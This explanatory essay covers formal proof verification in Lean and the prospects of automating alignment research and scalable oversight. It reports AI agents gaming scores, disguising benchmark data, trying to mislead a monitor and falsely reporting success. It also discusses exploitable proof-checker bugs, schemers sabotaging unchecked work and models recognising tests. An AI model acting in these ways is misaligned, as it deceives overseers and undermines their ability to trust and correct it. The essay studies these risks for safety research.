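The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents are very good at finding them. He published two reports on kernel bugs in August. An AI system could exploit such a bug to get its proof accepted without proving the theorem. The DeepMind agents described in the previous section did fool an automatic proof checker, but in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent attack Lean's kernel unless someone asked it to.

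Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that a false proof would have to pass several programs' checks. Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, with Joachim Breitner supervising closely. The proof assumes that the set theory it relies on is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and mathematicians used it to check Alpöge's proof.

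De Moura points out that a bug in the compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could still let an error through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, which has its own compiler. The two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Adding a second AI reviewer offers much less protection than adding a second compiler, since even strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

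### True, but not understood

One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Computers can quickly find fairly good answers to many of these problems, but the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than the standard method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

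The proof came with Lean code, but almost nobody had understood this proof or any of the others when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the release the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. He quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the argument. It is an error-correcting code, as is the one the rewinding prover uses, but it was unlike those she knew, and she called it "alien craziness".

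Some of Moshkovitz's difficulty came from the writing. The manuscript cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and it scattered related claims. She found it impossible to read without AI help and asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together what the paper claimed about one component. Better writing would have fixed that problem, but the code would still have been strange. She wrote her messages on the night of the release, so they don't show whether specialists would understand the code after a few months. If they would, the model was only ahead of them for a time. The kernel's result is the same either way, and nobody has to learn an unfamiliar concept to get it, whereas the grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

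People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Another October manuscript shows that the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis concerns can't lie in the outer part of the region where they might have been. Four other papers in the collection cite this result and depend only on its being true.

Understanding a proof helps people decide where else its ideas might work. In an update to his post, Aaronson expected mathematicians who understood the clever ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical. A Lean check also can't show whether a simpler argument exists. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural code could prove the same theorem. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results that AI has produced.

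### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Xena shows a version in Lean that makes the same claim for all natural numbers. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and both sides equal 0 when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

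Nobody can prove a false statement, so anyone who tried would eventually notice the mistake. But an AI system told to prove *or disprove* it could submit the three zeros, and the kernel would correctly accept them as a disproof, even though the real theorem would be unaffected. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, and for results of this kind it is especially important to check that the formal statement has no such loophole.

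Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. Lean's home page has a proof that every number above 1 has a prime factor. It defines a prime as a number above 1 that can't be divided by any smaller number above 1. If someone left out the requirement that a prime be above 1, then 1 would count as a prime, because there are no smaller numbers above 1 to divide it. Since 1 divides everything, it would be a "prime factor" of every number, and the theorem would have a one-line proof. The theorem's wording would be the same, so a reviewer who skipped the definition would see nothing wrong.

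A mathematician might become suspicious if a hard theorem turned out to be easy to prove. A system trained only to get proofs accepted would have no reason to stop, and it might find a loophole long before it found the intended proof.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, the code correctly proved some other result and did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive result in itself. A reader who saw only that the code had passed would be wrong about what the computer had checked.

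Some formal statements take much more work to check than others. The statement about the zeros takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which experts have checked. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that was open when OpenAI made its release, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs.

The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread through an AI-written library. An expert reading one line a minute would need about 93 hours to read them. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

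He says by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a definition so loose that it let in extra groups would leave the theorem true but weaker. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against the first mistake but no evidence against the second.

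People can at least stop the prover from changing the theorem it was asked to prove. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, asked other Lean users how to tell whether a finished proof had slightly altered the theorem or added an assumption. A script on Reservoir, a site that lists Lean packages, compares the submission with a fixed file containing the original statement. It also rejects proofs that use axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel.

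None of this helps if the fixed file is wrong. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* therefore writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. This is sensible, because a person who writes the statement doesn't have to work out what a model meant by it.

### Manuscripts with and without proof code

OpenAI's earlier results had received more human attention. In May 2026 it released a disproof of Paul Erdős's 80-year-old geometry conjecture. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that OpenAI consulted mathematicians to verify the disproof and that people rewrote it to make it clear. In August, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into ten papers, and the model then formalised them.

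With 722 manuscripts, this was no longer practical. Roughly 400 had no Lean code. At two weeks each, they would take one specialist 16 working years to check, and many are in fields with only a few specialists. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

| | With Lean code | Without Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manuscripts | about 45% | about 55% |
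| Who or what checks each step | the kernel | specialists or AI reviewers |
| What people must read | the statement and its definitions | the whole argument |
| Withdrawn on 7 October | none | three |

The sign error ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that two others had taken from it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The kernel would have rejected the faulty step wherever it appeared in the paper. A human reader can easily miss one wrong sign, especially when the overall argument makes sense.

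The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean protected the other papers. All three came from a single mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway. The way Lean's kernel works is better evidence.

Lean also makes it harder for errors to spread from one paper to the next. In ordinary mathematics, an author can rely on another paper just by citing it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new papers from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either paper when Leech and colleagues wrote about the manuscript. A Lean proof must include the proof of every earlier result it uses or state that result as an assumption. Readers can find these assumptions by having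 Lean list the axioms used and by reading the theorem's statement.

The proofs with code took far less time to recheck because the kernel removed most of the reading, but people still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Someone outside OpenAI rechecked the result about the zeros within four days. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done this for many of the papers, though he saw no reason to expect them to fail the check.

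Formal checking also leaves out much of what mathematicians expect of a paper, such as giving proper credit. In August, experts had accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Moshkovitz complained about irrelevant citations in the Unique Games paper.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition added in haste to a shared library would be particularly harmful, because every later theorem that used it would inherit the mistake.

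### Other work that a machine can check

Formal checking works for mathematics because people can state a theorem exactly, a proof breaks into steps that a program can check one at a time, and whether a step is valid doesn't depend on anyone's values or preferences. The debate protocols that use human judgement as an oracle are for questions that do depend on values or preferences, such as whether a contract clause is fair, which no proof checker can decide.

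In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, complains that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about its method. He suggests that the method might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit Lean in a field where computers can verify answers. The proofs that passed the kernel are correct in either case, but overseers can infer little from them about how far to trust the same model on work that no program can check.

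Software shares some of these features, because engineers can state exactly what a program must do and prove that it does so. With Con-leche, for example, people can rely on code that Claude wrote without following every line of its proof. In *Clever*, a set of programming tasks from 2025, a model must turn a plain-language request into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote. The model must then write a program and prove that it meets the human-written specification. All the models that *Clever* tested struggled with this, though AI systems have become far better at formal proof since then.

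Deciding what to prove is often the harder part. One task in Stanford's *VeriBench* is a program that adds two numbers, with a test that 1 and 2 give 3. If the specification contained only that test, a program that always returned 3 would meet it, and the proof would be valid. VeriBench therefore compares formal versions of a program by whether they compile and by how much of the intended behaviour they capture.

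A proof could help with the bank's third system, whose design no engineer understands, because it covers every case, including those the tests miss. Suppose the system proves that no transfer changes the total amount of money in all the accounts. The bank can rely on this without understanding the design. But a program that refused every transfer, or sent every payment to the wrong customer, would also meet this requirement. The engineers would have to add that each payment reaches the right account and arrives only once, along with anything else they want from the software. They can write these requirements without understanding the system's central idea, but the proof won't cover any they forget.

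## Automated alignment research: work with no reliable checker

Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the right goals, relies mostly on experiments and arguments that people have to judge. Nobody knows how to write "this AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended" as a theorem that a proof checker could confirm. One leading proposal for speeding up alignment research is to have AI systems do most of it.

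Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of research, and that people may have to finish it quickly if AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. Human researchers are slow, scarce and less clever than advanced AI. Automated researchers could work faster, in far larger numbers and eventually with ideas that people don't have. Whoever judges their work would therefore face a speed gap, a quantity gap and a qualitative gap at once.

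*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how people might hand alignment research over to AI. Each generation of AI would research how to align the next, and the evidence would go into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability were high enough, the developer would deploy the new system, which would then help to assess its successor. At first, AI agents would run experiments while people chose the targets and weighed the evidence. Later, the agents would invent research methods and write the assessments, increasingly in terms unfamiliar to people. People would then review the work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

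### Ten kinds of misbehaviour, each with a score

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that resembles the early stage of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, lying under pressure, obeying instructions hidden in data, and answering confidently without knowing the answer.

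Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor, which was also Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

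Each problem had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and 2% of it on a third gives an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of only 17%. If the model's score doesn't improve on even one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

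The agents raised the score on all ten problems, and their top method for each problem also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The researchers then tested one leading method per problem in two new settings. In the first, an AI auditor invented scenarios and talked to the models for one, three or five turns. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. In the second, the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

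The training made models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following. But their tests were small enough to miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points, so passing them ruled out little beyond a severe loss.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The researchers paid people $150 an hour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the training hardware. Giving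 agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, agents exploited the same noise by running a method again in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". Other agents disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model that cheated, and AI reviewers often share blind spots, so the true number could be higher.

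In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for oversight by weaker systems, though Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit.

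A measurable score made all of this possible because nobody had to decide which ideas were good. Reading the 1,601 short papers at half an hour each would take one person 20 working weeks. With a score, the researchers could ignore nearly all of them and examine those that scored highest. The agents' speed and numbers also helped the overseers, since a bad idea wasted only half an hour of computing.

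People still chose the benchmarks, and they inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each before accepting it. The choice mattered because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to new tests. The agents' methods were mostly familiar. On the problem of agreeing with mistaken users, for example, 98% of them followed the same published approach. The experiment therefore shows that people can oversee AI that is faster and more numerous when they have a good score, but it hardly tests whether they can oversee AI that reasons in ways they can't understand.

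### Judging the research or the researcher

Without a score, an overseer can examine either the research or the process that produced it. The bank from earlier sections could review a change to its software, or check how the AI system that wrote the change was trained and how often that system's earlier changes failed. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and expects overseers to combine them, as people do when they judge human experts.

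Debate, recursive reward modelling and AI-assisted review all help people judge an AI system's outputs. To judge the process behind them, researchers test the system on work they can check and try to predict how it will behave on work they can't, and they may also inspect its internal activity. Carlsmith thinks the behavioural tests can be extremely powerful, even with little insight into the system's internals, as long as the system is not scheming. A schemer could do honest work where people could check it and sabotage the rest. It could also withhold good research it was capable of producing.

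Good behaviour on one task can fail to carry over to another even when a system isn't scheming. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving described Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did so fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks AI companies rely on this too much.

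Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, as Anthropic's agents did. The next is ordinary science and mathematics, where people can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its predictions come true, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, experiments and proofs settle little, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Much alignment research is ordinary science, but some is conceptual. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in a test, but they can't settle by experiment what would count as good evidence that a much more powerful successor was honest.

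Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of judging such work. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and the detection of scheming, and the methods they improve could help people judge the conceptual part. This depends on the methods still working when people use them to judge arguments instead of experiments. Most of the debate experiments in earlier sections used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the methods will.

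He doubts that AI assistance could let average online workers evaluate new research in string theory. An honest debater might narrow a dispute to a single equation, but, as in the debate over "free functors", the worker may not know what the terms mean or why it matters.

The online workers lack the skill to judge the research, but physicists have it, and a worker might become a physicist after enough years of study. If an automated researcher went beyond the best physicists, those physicists would be in the same position as the workers, but with nobody to teach them. Sandwiching, which checks non-experts' judgments against those of experts, could test untrained judges on existing string theory but not physicists on the newer work, because no human experts could check their judgments.

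### Is checking easier than producing?

Many oversight plans assume that checking research is easier than doing it. This can be true for some answers to a question but not for others.

If a model deceives its users in one conversation out of a million, a researcher who samples conversations at random needs about 700,000 of them for an even chance of finding a case. Anyone who can recognise the deception can then confirm it by reading that one conversation, so checking the finding is hundreds of thousands of times easier than producing it.

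Suppose an automated researcher reports that the model never deceives its users. The report contains no example to check, so a checker who doesn't trust it has to repeat the search. The checker would need about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears once in a million. If the model has a million conversations a day, it could deceive someone every day and still have a 90% chance of passing a test of 100,000 conversations.

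An opposing debater could look for counterexamples, but, as with obfuscated arguments, the debater's failure to find one may prove little.

Safety claims are usually of this harder kind because they are claims that something will not happen. The search also has to cover the situations that matter, some of which are too dangerous to create. A developer can test whether a model steals money from a pretend bank account but can't safely give it control of an army to see whether it would seize power.

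### Ten studies with one flaw

Because the most important test is too dangerous, researchers have to measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal about what the system would do with real power. Bowkis and colleagues call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people's judgements about it are systematically flawed. They compare it to 19th-century physics, when most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and a better theory corrected that mistake. A mistake about alignment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone could correct the mistake.

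Another task of this kind is combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all conclude that it is safe. A safe system always passes a study, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe system passes all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies used scenarios the system could recognise as tests, and so behaved well in all of them. If they don't share this flaw, each study wrongly passes an unsafe system 11% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 20%. The table shows the chance that the system is unsafe after each number of favourable studies.

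| Favourable studies | Independent errors | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

In both cases, a reader sees ten favourable studies that are equally reliable individually, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the difference. A hundred more studies with the same possible flaw would leave the risk at about 9%, whereas one more study with a different method and the same 20% error rate would reduce it to 2%. That is a much larger reduction than the third to tenth studies achieved together.

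Human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with automated research, because the agents may be copies of one model and may produce too many studies for anyone to trace all the connections. The Anthropic experiment gives this some support, since nearly every method for one problem came from the same published approach. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which human researchers also read, so it doesn't show that agents are less varied than people. On two problems, the agents did switch to an approach that worked better, but they could tell it was better because they had a score.

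Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and leaves the name visible to the model it is testing. The model could then detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour would prove little. A reviewer who knew to look for this could correct it in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from wording that looks normal to a person.

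Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80 of them. If the agent trains on the reviewers' ratings, it might eliminate 76 of those 80 and none of the others. Its reports would then contain 24 errors, but reviewers would miss 20 of them, or 83%, compared with 20% before. The reports would still be better than the old ones unless readers trusted them too much or the agent learned to make new errors that reviewers couldn't see.

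Irving compared this second danger to training a Go program against one weak opponent. The program learns moves that exploit the opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. He has noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against beginners.

This can happen without an agent deliberately sabotaging the research. Current models already cut corners on hard work. Bowkis and colleagues quote developers' figures showing that, when given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so their warning about errors nobody will catch is a prediction. An experiment could test it only on tasks where someone eventually learned the right answer.

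### Can oversight reach superintelligence?

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent opponent of building superintelligence under current conditions. They began by taking turns to state beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align superintelligence. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. They then discussed Resolution, the alignment research organisation Irving co-founded, before discussing scalable oversight in depth.

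*The Problem*, a 2025 post that Yudkowsky co-wrote, supports his position by arguing that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the first critical attempt. A commenter on the post compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Even if the dragon took a decade to grow up, experience with it while it was young and harmless might not apply once it was strong enough to burn the city down.

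Another participant replied that a difference between the test and the real situation is not enough to predict failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a safety method will fail, someone has to identify what changes and why the method depends on it. The strongest case for pessimism is a system that is working against its developers, because it could wait to misbehave until it was able to win. If a system isn't working against them, evidence from weaker models may be much more useful.

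Irving agrees with some of the pessimists' premises. He told 80,000 Hours that alignment offers few chances to learn from failure, and that no current method definitely works at scale. He said obfuscated arguments could undermine every form of scalable oversight. He also doubted that current experiments reveal much about debates between superintelligent systems, because today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can keep a debate going for hours.

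Irving's hope comes partly from how much control people have over the rules. He described how Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, wrote bills with hidden clauses that increased his own power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, but an equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out in time. Developers can give an AI system such an opponent, watch both more closely than anyone can watch a politician, and change the rules when they find a loophole. They may also not need to specify the right goals perfectly if training tends to correct small errors, though Irving doesn't know whether it does.

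Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of its theoretical work, because people can check proofs far more reliably than most alignment research. The proofs would be about simplified models of superintelligence, such as a system with many powerful rules of thumb. A program could confirm that an oversight method works in such a model, but people would have to judge whether the model leaves out something important about real AI systems. Here too, a proof could be correct but prove the wrong statement, and the statement is much harder to get right in this case.

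The most explicit account of what debate would need is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote. It sets out four conditions for *outer alignment*, meaning that training rewards the behaviour people actually want:

- Developers train the system through debate, with rules under which honesty is the best strategy.
- They have exploration guarantees, which are reasons to believe that training has tried enough strategies to find the best ones. Otherwise an honest debater might never learn the reply that exposes a lie.
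- They have a solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is only a partial one.
- The people who settle the final questions give good enough answers.

Researchers have not shown that all four conditions hold for any powerful system. The small models in the first prover-estimator training experiment barely learned to debate, so exploration is a practical difficulty too. The fourth condition is hardest to meet on the fuzzy tasks that automated researchers would have to do, because people's answers on such tasks are unreliable by definition. Even if training rewarded the right behaviour, a system might still learn a different goal that earned the same rewards.

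Buhl, Pfau and Irving worked on both the safety case and the later warning about automated research. In the warning, they and Bowkis add that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. A debater could point out that ten studies share a method, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely the method is to be wrong.

As of November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better automatic graders and fixes for reward hacking to work for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors. People would then have to judge that solution under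 great time pressure, with help from the systems that produced it. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.
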